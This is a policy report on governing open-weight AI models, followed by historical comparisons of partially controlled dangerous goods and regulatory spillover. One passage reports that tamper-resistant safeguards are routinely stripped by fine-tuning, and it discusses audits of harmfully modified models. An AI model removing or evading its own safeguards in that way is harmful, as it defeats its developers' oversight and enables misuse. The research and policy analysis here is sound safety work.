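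Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out much of virology without ruining a general assistant, whereas a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it. A delay of a few months also helps defenders least in biology, so a model that lacks the knowledge altogether would be more valuable there. Filtering does not reliably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, because neither depends on specialized facts.

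### Safeguards that resist removal

Other researchers try to train a finished model so that its safeguards survive later changes, so far with poor results. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of these defences often claim they withstand thousands of training examples, but independent testers usually undo them within several hundred steps. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five hardened against tampering, and defeated the safeguards of every one.

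The gap between inventors' and independent results is also a reason for caution about *Deep Ignorance*, because the same team built the filtered models and ran the attacks on them.

A newer approach collects risky knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a study by the company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology text, the virology module always learned from it, while the shared core did so only part of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removed most of what the model had learned specifically about virology.

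The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A single training run did about as well as five separate runs that each filtered out different subjects, and it used a fifth of the compute. A developer could offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through an API and publish the weights without the virology module. That would remove one commercial argument against filtering, that the developer also loses the knowledge for its legitimate customers.

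Modules also coped better than filtering with badly sorted data. For each model, Roland and colleagues measured how far through training an ordinary model would be when it predicted text on the removed subjects equally well. With half of the labels missing, the ordinary model matched the modular model 60% of the way through training and the filtered model 85% of the way through, so the modular model had less of the unwanted knowledge. The 60% figure overstates how much virology the modular model knew, because at this size much of a model's skill at predicting virology text is skill at predicting English.

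The evidence does not yet justify relying on this method for a frontier release. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the later training that turns a network into a useful assistant would erode the separation. Roland and colleagues also tested resistance with only about half a million tokens of further training, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

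### Testing and staged release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes data filtering and full-access audits as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. In a full-access audit, testers get the weights before the public does and find out what a modified version could do. Testers who could only send questions to the original model would miss this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing harmfully modified versions before release.

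Developers can also release a model in stages, first to a few testers, then as a public service, and finally as a download. The stages before the download give the developer a chance to notice misuse while it can still withdraw the model. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. Eleven days may be enough to spot an obvious fault, but not to retrain a large model and test it again.

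A more unusual stage would be to publish most of the network's layers and keep the rest on the developer's servers. Users could then study and adapt much of the model, but would need the developer's cooperation each time they ran it. Casper and colleagues warn that this slows the model and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if the developer holds back only a small part of the model.

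### What can export law reach?

Export law has far more power over a hosted model than over a published one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export law can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. In Khawam's opening example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

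National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

The government could in principle require developers to get a licence before publishing a model's weights. The Biden administration's 2025 controls on model weights excluded published ones, and Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls. Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Licensing also raises a constitutional problem, because weights may count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers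 this unclear but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

American law could not make Moonshot apply for such a licence in China, but Chinese law could. On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed adding advanced AI models to its list of controlled exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the technical thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. If meeting the parameter threshold alone were enough, the rules would cover GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, but not GLM-5.4.

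The proposal exempts access through APIs and websites, so China would restrict the transfer of weights but not hosted services. The American order in June, by contrast, cut off a hosted service. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies already have to register certain transfers, such as licensing a technology to a foreign company. What counts as exporting a model is still unclear. The ministry may care more about keeping China's technological advantages than about preventing misuse, but a licensing office could stop a dangerous release for either reason.

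### Hosts, product builders and users

Once a model's weights are public, most people get the model from a platform or use it on someone else's computers. Hugging Face can remove models that break its rules, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to find them among so many others. Researchers are developing statistical tests and hidden marks in the weights to show which model another was derived from. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprints, which a careful person can avoid leaving but which still help investigators. If Hugging Face could recognize every modified copy of a dangerous model, it could remove them all from its platform at once, but copies on private machines would remain.

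Truth on the Market argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to act. Many users go through such companies. According to National Law Review's figures for mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The figure covers only one platform, and it isn't clear how many of those requests went to open-weight models, but each passed through at least one company that could have filtered it or refused the customer.

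Duties on hosts would be most effective for the largest models, which are usually the most capable. The duties would become less effective as developers make smaller models more capable. Customers whom these hosts refuse could still go to a host in a country without such duties.

Application builders can do more about accidents than about crime. A hospital that builds an assistant on a downloaded model can filter its answers, limit what it may do without approval and keep logs. These measures help protect the patients and staff who use the assistant, but they don't stop criminals, who wouldn't use it. In a Tech Policy Press essay, MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but would still require developers to reduce foreseeable risks, because everyday use of an open model can do harm just as everyday use of a closed one can.

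A user's legal duties are the same whether or not a model's weights are public. Fraud committed with a downloaded model is still fraud, and the police can follow the stolen money without knowing which model wrote the scam emails.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In July the companies argued publicly over which of these controls Washington should use. Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese laboratories. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, Nvidia and 24 other companies and groups say open weights let small organizations build on advanced AI and keep customers from being tied to one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, arguing that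 defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect.

Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* listed more than 270 signatories by August 3, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on July 27 that it had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

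Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model, which it might never publish. Misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons comes second, and there he thinks open weights may add to the danger. He proposed three measures:

- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling
- crack down on industrial-scale distillation
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

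He wrote that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

The two sides agree on more than the quarrel suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both want targeted measures against the improper copying of closed models, although the letter also defends distillation as an ordinary technique. They disagree more about evidence. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested for danger before release. He has the better argument on open weights, because publishing them is irreversible.

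They also disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's case is strongest for software, where Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack on its own systems. Amodei has his strongest case in biology, because he expects defenders to need years to respond to a pathogen that an attacker could make quickly.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia would lose chip sales under tighter export controls, which the letter doesn't mention. Several other signatories rent out computers that people use to run open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and both chip controls and action against distillation would slow its cheapest competitors. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the leading closed developers would gain most from a crackdown. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says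 he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

Google and OpenAI also earn their money mainly from closed models, yet they signed, so a company's business model doesn't determine which side it takes. Mandatory testing is the hardest of Amodei's proposals to explain by self-interest. Anthropic could bear the cost more easily than a small rival, but he spoke favourably of exempting less capable models, and Anthropic's own models would have to pass the tests.

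## What happened when other dangerous goods were only partly controlled?

Nobody has measured how total harm changes when closed AI models refuse people who can download another model. Researchers have measured similar effects for household gas, pesticides and illegal drugs, after a government or company restricted one dangerous product but left alternatives available. In Sri Lanka, a rise in suicides by other means offset about half of the fall in pesticide deaths. In the United States, making a painkiller harder to abuse did not measurably reduce overdose deaths, because some users moved to heroin. Two attempts to control software are closer to the AI case, but the data on them are much poorer.

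### Fewer deaths, although alternatives remained

In the early 1960s, the gas that British households used for cooking and heating was poisonous. The medical officer of health for Kensington & Chelsea Borough reported that it accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales between 1960 and 1964. The gas industry then moved to less toxic supplies, mainly for commercial reasons. The total number of suicides fell even though other means remained available, which would not have happened if everyone had switched to another method.

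*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) compared suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 with the falling toxicity of domestic gas. As the gas became less toxic, gas suicides declined markedly among men and women of all ages. Suicides by other means generally rose, in some groups by a lot, so some people probably switched methods. Kreitman concluded that the change in the gas had probably caused the decline, and that better psychiatric services or voluntary organizations could not have done so.

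The economy doesn't explain the fall either. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, note that the suicide rate fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose, contrary to earlier British experience. Between 1955 and 1980, suicides by methods other than gas had a correlation of 0.88 with unemployment. This is only weak evidence that rising unemployment caused some of the apparent switching to other methods, because any two figures that climb over the same 25 years will correlate.

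The extent of switching is clearer in Sri Lanka. In 1995 it had the world's highest suicide rate, about 47 per 100,000 people, according to *Prospective policy analysis*, and pesticides caused most of the deaths. The government had banned several of the most toxic pesticides by 1997, and by 2005 the suicide rate had fallen to 24 per 100,000. It phased out three more between 2008 and 2011. Farmers could still buy other pesticides, and other means of suicide remained available.

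Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to estimate how many suicides there would have been if the trend from 2001 to 2010 had continued. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected (95% confidence interval 574 to 1,389) and 495 fewer suicides in total (191 to 828). The overall suicide rate fell from 18.3 per 100,000 in 2011 to 14.3 in 2015.

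On these figures, additional deaths by other means offset about 47% of the reduction in pesticide deaths, which corresponds to the leakage rate in the substitution formula. This estimate is rough because the two numbers behind it come from separate statistical models. The paper gives two figures for the additional deaths by other means, 394 in a table and 645 in the text. The smaller figure fits the total better, but even the larger one leaves a net reduction of nearly 300 deaths a year.

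The study had no comparison country, so something else might have lowered the suicide rate at the same time. Knipe and colleagues considered better health care and falling unemployment, but these changed gradually, while pesticide deaths dropped suddenly. Farmers also used fewer pesticides for a while, but pesticide deaths kept falling after that trend partly reversed in 2013. Hospital records from 2004 to 2019, analysed in *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka*, show no rise in deaths from other kinds of poisoning that would have offset the decline. Rice yields increased over the study period, so the bans do not seem to have harmed farmers much.

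For many people, the crisis probably passed before they could switch to other means. Knipe and colleagues note that most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive, and that restrictions work particularly well against impulsive acts with low intent. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* credits the bans with helping to reduce suicide dramatically among young men and older women, but finds that young women still had the highest rate among women, so restrictions alone may not be enough for them.

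Sri Lanka could stop imports for the whole country, and the pesticides already on farms eventually ran out, but downloaded models never do. Open-weight models also become more dangerous every few months, which the alternatives in Sri Lanka did not. The two suicide cases are therefore a better guide to misuse by people who act on impulse than to misuse by organized attackers, who plan ahead and can wait for the next release.

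### A shortage that lasted months

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the ingredients illegal producers used to make methamphetamine. Other suppliers remained in business, and the shutdowns did nothing to reduce demand for the drug.

The shutdown was sudden, so *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) could compare conditions just before and just after it. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions to drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. The study found no sign of a substantial reduction in property or violent crime.

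The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were close to theirs within 18 months. If hospital admissions rose at a steady rate over those 18 months, the shutdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of them. That is a worthwhile result for closing two companies, but keeping admissions down would have required further action.

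Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) explain in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that other producers can make up the supply lost to a restriction, or users can switch to a different product. Methamphetamine producers made up the lost supply themselves by replacing regulated ingredients with unregulated ones.

Later American restrictions on ingredients helped to reduce domestic production of methamphetamine, but foreign producers kept up the supply with a cheaper and purer drug. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites official figures that domestic production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, while Mexico became the major supplier. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66, and average purity rose from 56% to 92%.

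The closest parallel in AI to controls on drug ingredients is the US restriction on Chinese developers' access to computing power, though those developers can look for other suppliers, such as Huawei. Drug producers need new ingredients for every batch, so a shortage soon affects their customers. A chip shortage, by contrast, delays a developer's next model but doesn't stop people from using the one they have already downloaded.

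Delay may also be more useful in software than it was with methamphetamine, because a flaw that a software company fixes during a delay stays fixed. When the methamphetamine supply recovered, hospitals faced much the same problem as before.

### When users moved to something worse

In 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to abuse. Patients who took it as prescribed got the same pain relief. The company stopped shipping the old pills in August, and self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% by 2014. No other company could legally make the old pills, so producers could not replace the lost supply the way they had with methamphetamine. Users could still turn to other opioids, including heroin.

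Heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people between 2010 and 2014. A national rise could have many causes, so Alpert and colleagues compared states. Before the new pill came out, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states with high misuse, such as Rhode Island.

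Before 2010, states with high and low OxyContin misuse had nearly identical levels of and trends in heroin deaths. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in states where misuse had been common. Each additional percentage point of earlier misuse led to about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013.

Alpert and colleagues also tested other explanations. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, and heroin prices had not fallen more in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. Florida had closed many clinics that prescribed opioids too freely at about the same time, but excluding Florida hardly changed the result. The new pill could account for as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That figure is an extrapolation to a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse, so it is less certain than the difference between real states.

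The new pill probably prevented some deaths from prescription opioids, but more deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids offset that benefit. Alpert and colleagues found no net reduction in overdose deaths in the first three years, though their estimate is too imprecise to exclude a small decrease or increase. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) also concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the pill prevented. Heroin deaths grew more where heroin and opioids had been easier to get before the change.

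The longer-term results look worse. *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) found that deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine later increased more in the states that the reformulation had affected most. Powell and Pacula conclude that the move to illegal markets raised the overall overdose rate, which would mean that leakage eventually exceeded 100%.

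Other research found that people who had misused OxyContin before the change were not relatively more likely to take up heroin afterwards. Both results could be true, because deaths can rise sharply even if only a few people move to a much more dangerous drug. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin, which is only about 23% of the whole group.

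Under the substitution formula, a restriction stops reducing harm when the substitute is 1/s times as harmful as the original, where s is the share of blocked users who switch to it. With 23% switching, a substitute 4.3 times as deadly would cancel the benefit even if everyone else had given up drugs, and only 3% reported doing so.

OxyContin users who switched to heroin moved to a more lethal drug, whereas someone who switches from the best closed AI model to the best open one still usually gets a less capable model. Many OxyContin users were also addicted and kept seeking opioids after the pill changed. A ransomware gang may be just as persistent because it profits from its attacks, but a teenager experimenting with Claude is unlikely to be.

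The new pill might also do more good in the long run than it did in its first years. Alpert and colleagues point out that it could deter people who had never misused opioids from starting, even though it came too late for existing users. Safeguards on closed models could similarly keep some novices from learning how to commit AI-assisted crime, a benefit that would not show up in a count of existing criminals.

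### Encryption, which fitted in a book

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, but Americans could use it freely at home. Companies often sold a weaker version abroad, with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which is few enough to search by computer. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days by trying possible values on a network of workstations. The 128-bit keys in American versions have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

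Despite US export controls, anyone abroad who was determined to get strong encryption could do so. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP came out in the United States in 1991 and soon spread to other countries over the internet. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could export legally, and scanned it into computers in Europe. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

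There is no good estimate of how many criminals or hostile governments used weaker encryption because of these rules. The controls probably did affect people who used whatever encryption came with their browser. This may have helped American intelligence agencies, but it also left ordinary users abroad less secure. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into accepting them.

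Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so restricting it was likely to hurt defenders. Capable AI models help both attackers and defenders. They are also much harder to reproduce than an encryption program, which a good programmer could write from published mathematics. Controls on closed models can therefore delay the spread of a capability for longer than the encryption rules did, but only until somebody publishes a comparable model.

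### The crackdown on Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security teams use to simulate attacks on their own networks. Britain's National Crime Agency says that criminals have used pirated copies since the mid-2010s, and that the program's training guides and videos let people with little skill or money launch serious attacks. A pirated copy, like an open-weight model, keeps working whatever its developer does.

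Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, and its partners therefore went after the servers that criminals were using. An attacker using Cobalt Strike installs a small program on the victim's computer that receives commands from a server elsewhere, so shutting down the server cuts the attacker off from the victim. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that in March 2023 an American court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, to pursue these servers with the help of internet providers. In one week in June 2024, police forces led by the National Crime Agency targeted 690 installations in 27 countries and took down 593.

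In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorized copies the company observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The average time between detecting a copy and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra had an interest in a good result and did not explain how it counted the copies. The 80% figure also covers only copies that investigators could see, and does not measure how many attacks the campaign prevented.

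Other counts show that many malicious copies remained. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul - Dec 2025* identified 3,451 Cobalt Strike servers, down 16% from the previous six months. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike's share of the servers it linked to such tools fell from about two thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025. Part of that drop occurred because Recorded Future tracked more tools, and the number of Cobalt Strike detections declined only slightly. Most of the 80% fall Fortra reported could have happened before 2025, so these figures do not disprove it, but they do not independently support a reduction that large.

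Meanwhile, attackers were adopting Sliver, a free program that does much the same job as Cobalt Strike. In the second half of 2025, Spamhaus' count of Sliver servers rose from 1,177 to 1,904, while its count of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 656. The counts do not show whether the same people switched. In early 2026, Sliver became the most common program on Spamhaus' list, according to its *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026). But Recorded Future found that Sliver dropped out of the top five attack tools during 2025, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

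Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* (2022) described the move to Sliver seven months before the court order, so the crackdown can't have started it. Criminals and state-backed groups were already using Sliver alongside Cobalt Strike or in place of it, partly because defenders had become better at detecting Cobalt Strike. Better detection can push attackers towards a substitute, just as a legal restriction can.

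Spamhaus' totals show little sign of a lasting reduction in crime. It found 15,226 servers controlling all kinds of malicious software in the second half of 2023, 21,425 in the second half of 2025 and 14,952 in the first half of 2026. Most of these servers had nothing to do with Cobalt Strike, so the totals cannot show whether the campaign worked. The campaign almost certainly disrupted some attacks in progress, but nobody has shown that it reduced the total number.

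The campaign is a useful precedent for open-weight models on rented computers, because it interrupted criminals without recalling the software. A similar campaign would work less well against someone who runs a model on a private machine. Investigators can find a Cobalt Strike server because it has to communicate with its victims over the internet, but a model can write malicious code offline. Fortra could also take legal action against copies because they were unauthorized, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has usually given everyone permission to run it.

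### What separated success from failure?

Substitutes existed in all six cases, so their existence alone did not decide the outcome. The table compares the conditions that seem to have mattered more. The entries are judgements, because few of the studies measured these conditions directly.

| Restricted good | Effort needed to switch | Danger of the substitute | Persistence of users | Ease of copying the good | Effect on total harm |
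|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic household gas | Some | Mixed | Often low | Impossible | Fell |
| Most toxic pesticides | Some | Often lower | Often low | Impossible | Fell by about half as much as pesticide deaths |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | High for a few months, then low | Same drug | High | Producers needed new supplies for each batch | Fell, then recovered within 18 months |
| Old OxyContin pills | Low where heroin was easy to get | Much higher | High | Only one legal producer | No clear fall; probably rose later |
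| Strong encryption | Low for experts, higher for ordinary users | Equally strong products | Varied | Very easy | Not measured |
| Pirated Cobalt Strike | Low for skilled attackers | Similar | High | Very easy, but servers were visible | Not measured |

How persistent users are may matter more than how hard it is to switch. Many people in Sri Lanka never used another means of suicide, although they could have found one without a long search. A small obstacle was enough because the danger often passed quickly. Someone who still wants the same thing a month later will get past an obstacle that small, as many of the opioid users did. A chatbot's refusal should therefore stop many people who act on impulse, even if an open-weight model is only a few clicks away, but it should stop very few members of an espionage group.

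When people switch to a substitute, its danger limits how much harm the switch can do. Open-weight models are usually weaker than closed ones, which gives rules for closed models a protection that the OxyContin change lacked. This gap in capability has almost disappeared for fake sexual images, but it was still considerable for long hacking attacks in the summer of 2026.

Ease of copying determines what a government can usefully restrict. Pesticides and drug ingredients get used up, so stopping new supplies eventually affects everyone who uses them. A computer program never runs out, and the Cobalt Strike campaign had some success only because criminals also needed servers on the public internet, which they could lose. Many users of the largest open-weight models similarly depend on rented computers, which they could also lose.

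This matters most for biological weapons. Someone planning a biological attack would probably be persistent and could download a model, so those two conditions are unfavourable to partial control. But physical materials such as synthetic DNA can't be downloaded, so restricting them could still stop an attacker who already has the best open-weight model.

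## In other industries, have rules for some producers changed the conduct of the rest?

Rules for some producers have sometimes changed the conduct of the rest, though not always for the better. Every country eventually joined the treaty that protects the ozone layer, partly because members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. A carbon price in one region can lead factories elsewhere to produce and pollute more. The largest suppliers of synthetic DNA adopted safety checks before any law required them, but hundreds of smaller suppliers show no public sign of having done so.

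The substitution formula leaves out any effect that rules for some developers have on the conduct of others. Rules for OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce total risk by more than the formula implies if they also made Moonshot or Z.ai more careful, and by less if they made those developers less careful.

### How can a rule reach firms it doesn't bind?

A company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's rules, and may then find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Suppose a car maker sells 300,000 cars a year where the law requires a cleaner exhaust and 700,000 where it doesn't, and the cleaner exhaust costs $100 per car. Fitting it to the other 700,000 would cost $70 million. If making two versions would add $90 million to the company's costs, it saves money by fitting the cleaner exhaust to every car. If two versions would add only $20 million, it will make both, and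 the cars it sells outside the strict market will be no cleaner.

The political scientist David Vogel called this upward pull the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, after the state that led on car emission standards. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a volume of essays that grew out of the book, notes that virtually all scholars who have studied the question dispute the common view that global competition causes a race to the bottom. Developing countries that export cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. Evans (2018), in *Book Review*, credits not only market size but also the agencies that California created and the research it paid for.

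California seems to have had less influence outside the car industry. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, used each state's overall pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role in what other states did. The car example suggests this is because a company can run its Ohio factory by Ohio's rules and its California factory by California's, without having to choose one standard for both.

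The law professor Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the European Union. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that EU rules become entrenched in other countries without treaties or those countries' cooperation. She expanded the argument into a book in 2020. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of the book, recalls travelling regularly to Japan to brief manufacturers on new EU laws. Bradford expects the effect under five conditions:

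- the market is so large that companies will not give it up
- the regulator has the expertise and power to enforce its rules
- it prefers strict rules
- the rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, whereas capital can
- companies find it impractical to treat the strict market separately

Governments also copy one another's laws. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites a study that found strong signs of European privacy standards in other countries' laws, as governments tried to keep their access to the EU market. ITIF, a Washington think tank, objects that these rules may not suit local conditions and that the people affected had no vote on them. ITIF also calls market access conditions coercive, whereas Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* distinguishes Bradford's mechanism from coercion because it works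 through markets. This distinction may matter little to a small exporter with no other large customer.

Europe's influence on AI is less certain. CER's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* notes that Britain and the United States have deliberately chosen a different approach to regulating AI. It also argues that EU lawmakers have become over-confident that others will follow them and should concentrate on writing good rules.

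Buyers, insurers and professions can spread a practice where no government requires it. A 2022 California law directed the state university system to write guidance on buying synthetic DNA from responsible suppliers, according to the Center for Health Security. An insurer can refuse to cover a warehouse that has no sprinklers. Engineers who learn a safety routine at one company may keep using it at the next, but such a norm gives nobody the power to punish a firm that ignores it.

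### Why did every country join the ozone treaty?

In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The OECD pointed out that these chemicals do the same damage wherever they are released. A country could therefore stay out of the protocol, benefit from everyone else's cuts and host the factories that other countries were closing.

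The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members to make staying out expensive. UNEP's *Article 4* gave members one year from the treaty's start in January 1989 to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals and then ban imports of those, so a country that refused to join could lose its export market for refrigerators as well as for the gas inside them. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could no longer export the chemicals to countries that had not.

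The bans did not apply to a non-member that met the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it. Brack, who studied the treaty's trade measures, reports that negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of those measures. Some had wanted as many members as possible, while others had mainly wanted to stop the industry from moving to non-members.

The bans became more powerful as more countries joined. A non-member lost few customers while membership was small, but by 1997 163 countries had ratified the treaty, so a CFC factory outside it had hardly anyone left to sell to. Membership reached 170 countries by 2000 (DeSombre, 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*) and became universal in 2009 (WTO).

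The trade bans were only partly responsible for this success. Richer members also paid developing countries to convert their industries and gave them longer to do it, and chemical companies developed substitutes they could sell at a profit. We can't know how many countries would have joined in the 1990s for the money alone, without the bans. DeSombre's subtitle calls the experience "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular", a fair warning against expecting the same result elsewhere.

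The treaty's members also found a limit to what trade bans could enforce. A customs officer can test a cylinder of gas or look inside a refrigerator, but a circuit board cleaned with CFCs looks the same as one cleaned with another solvent. The members considered banning imports of such goods from non-members and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible.

### When the rest pollute more

Carbon dioxide poses the same problem as the circuit boards, because you can't tell from a steel beam how much coal its maker burned. Carbon leakage occurs partly because customers switch to factories that pay no carbon price. When the regulated region uses less coal and oil, world prices can also fall, which encourages other countries to burn more.

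The leakage rate is the share of the region's emissions cut that is offset by higher emissions elsewhere. It can also be negative, for example when a cleaner technology developed under the carbon price spreads abroad and reduces emissions there.

Most estimates of leakage come from economic models. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) collected 310 estimates from 25 studies. The models suggest that a border carbon adjustment, which charges importers for the emissions behind their goods, removes more than half of the average leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed models of schemes in which companies trade a limited number of emission permits, and found higher average leakage and a much wider range of estimates.

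| Estimate | Leakage | World reduction per 100 tons cut inside |
|---|---|---|
| Branger and Quirion, average | 14% | 86 tons |
| Branger and Quirion, average with a border charge | 6% | 94 tons |
| Chen and colleagues, average | 27% | 73 tons |
| Chen and colleagues, highest | 90% | 10 tons |
| Chen and colleagues, lowest | −8% | 108 tons |

Even the highest estimate in the table leaves a net reduction, but some models may miss part of the leakage. Chen and colleagues describe an American model that estimated leakage at 42%. Its developers warned that rising coal exports and gas production could push the true total above 100%.

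Companies' actual behavior has looked less alarming so far. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies of international trade and found no statistically significant effect. But most of the research covers years when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so a stricter scheme might have driven more business away.

Across four studies, companies facing a carbon price put more of their new investment in places without one. This shift can take years to appear in trade figures, because a company usually keeps running its existing plant and builds the next one elsewhere. If AI rules have a similar effect, data on which models customers buy today would not show it either.

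Companies with sites both inside and outside a carbon-pricing scheme have responded in opposite ways. In China's regional trials, regulated firms shifted emissions to sister firms outside the rules, even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a ton. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies also cut emissions at sites outside the schemes. A firm that has learned to save energy in one building can save money by doing the same in another.

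Leakage falls as carbon pricing covers more of the world's emissions. In the models, each additional ten percentage points of coverage lowers the leakage rate by about 4.7 points. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Adding one large producer can therefore matter more than tightening the rules for all the producers already covered.

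### A voluntary code for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order synthetic DNA online, mostly for ordinary research, but someone could also use it to build a pathogen. After scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, private developers wrote software that checks orders for dangerous sequences (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Suppliers could choose whether to use it.

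Five companies then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen both orders and customers. They estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Major Chinese suppliers, including BGI, later joined, although China had no national screening policy. The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary.

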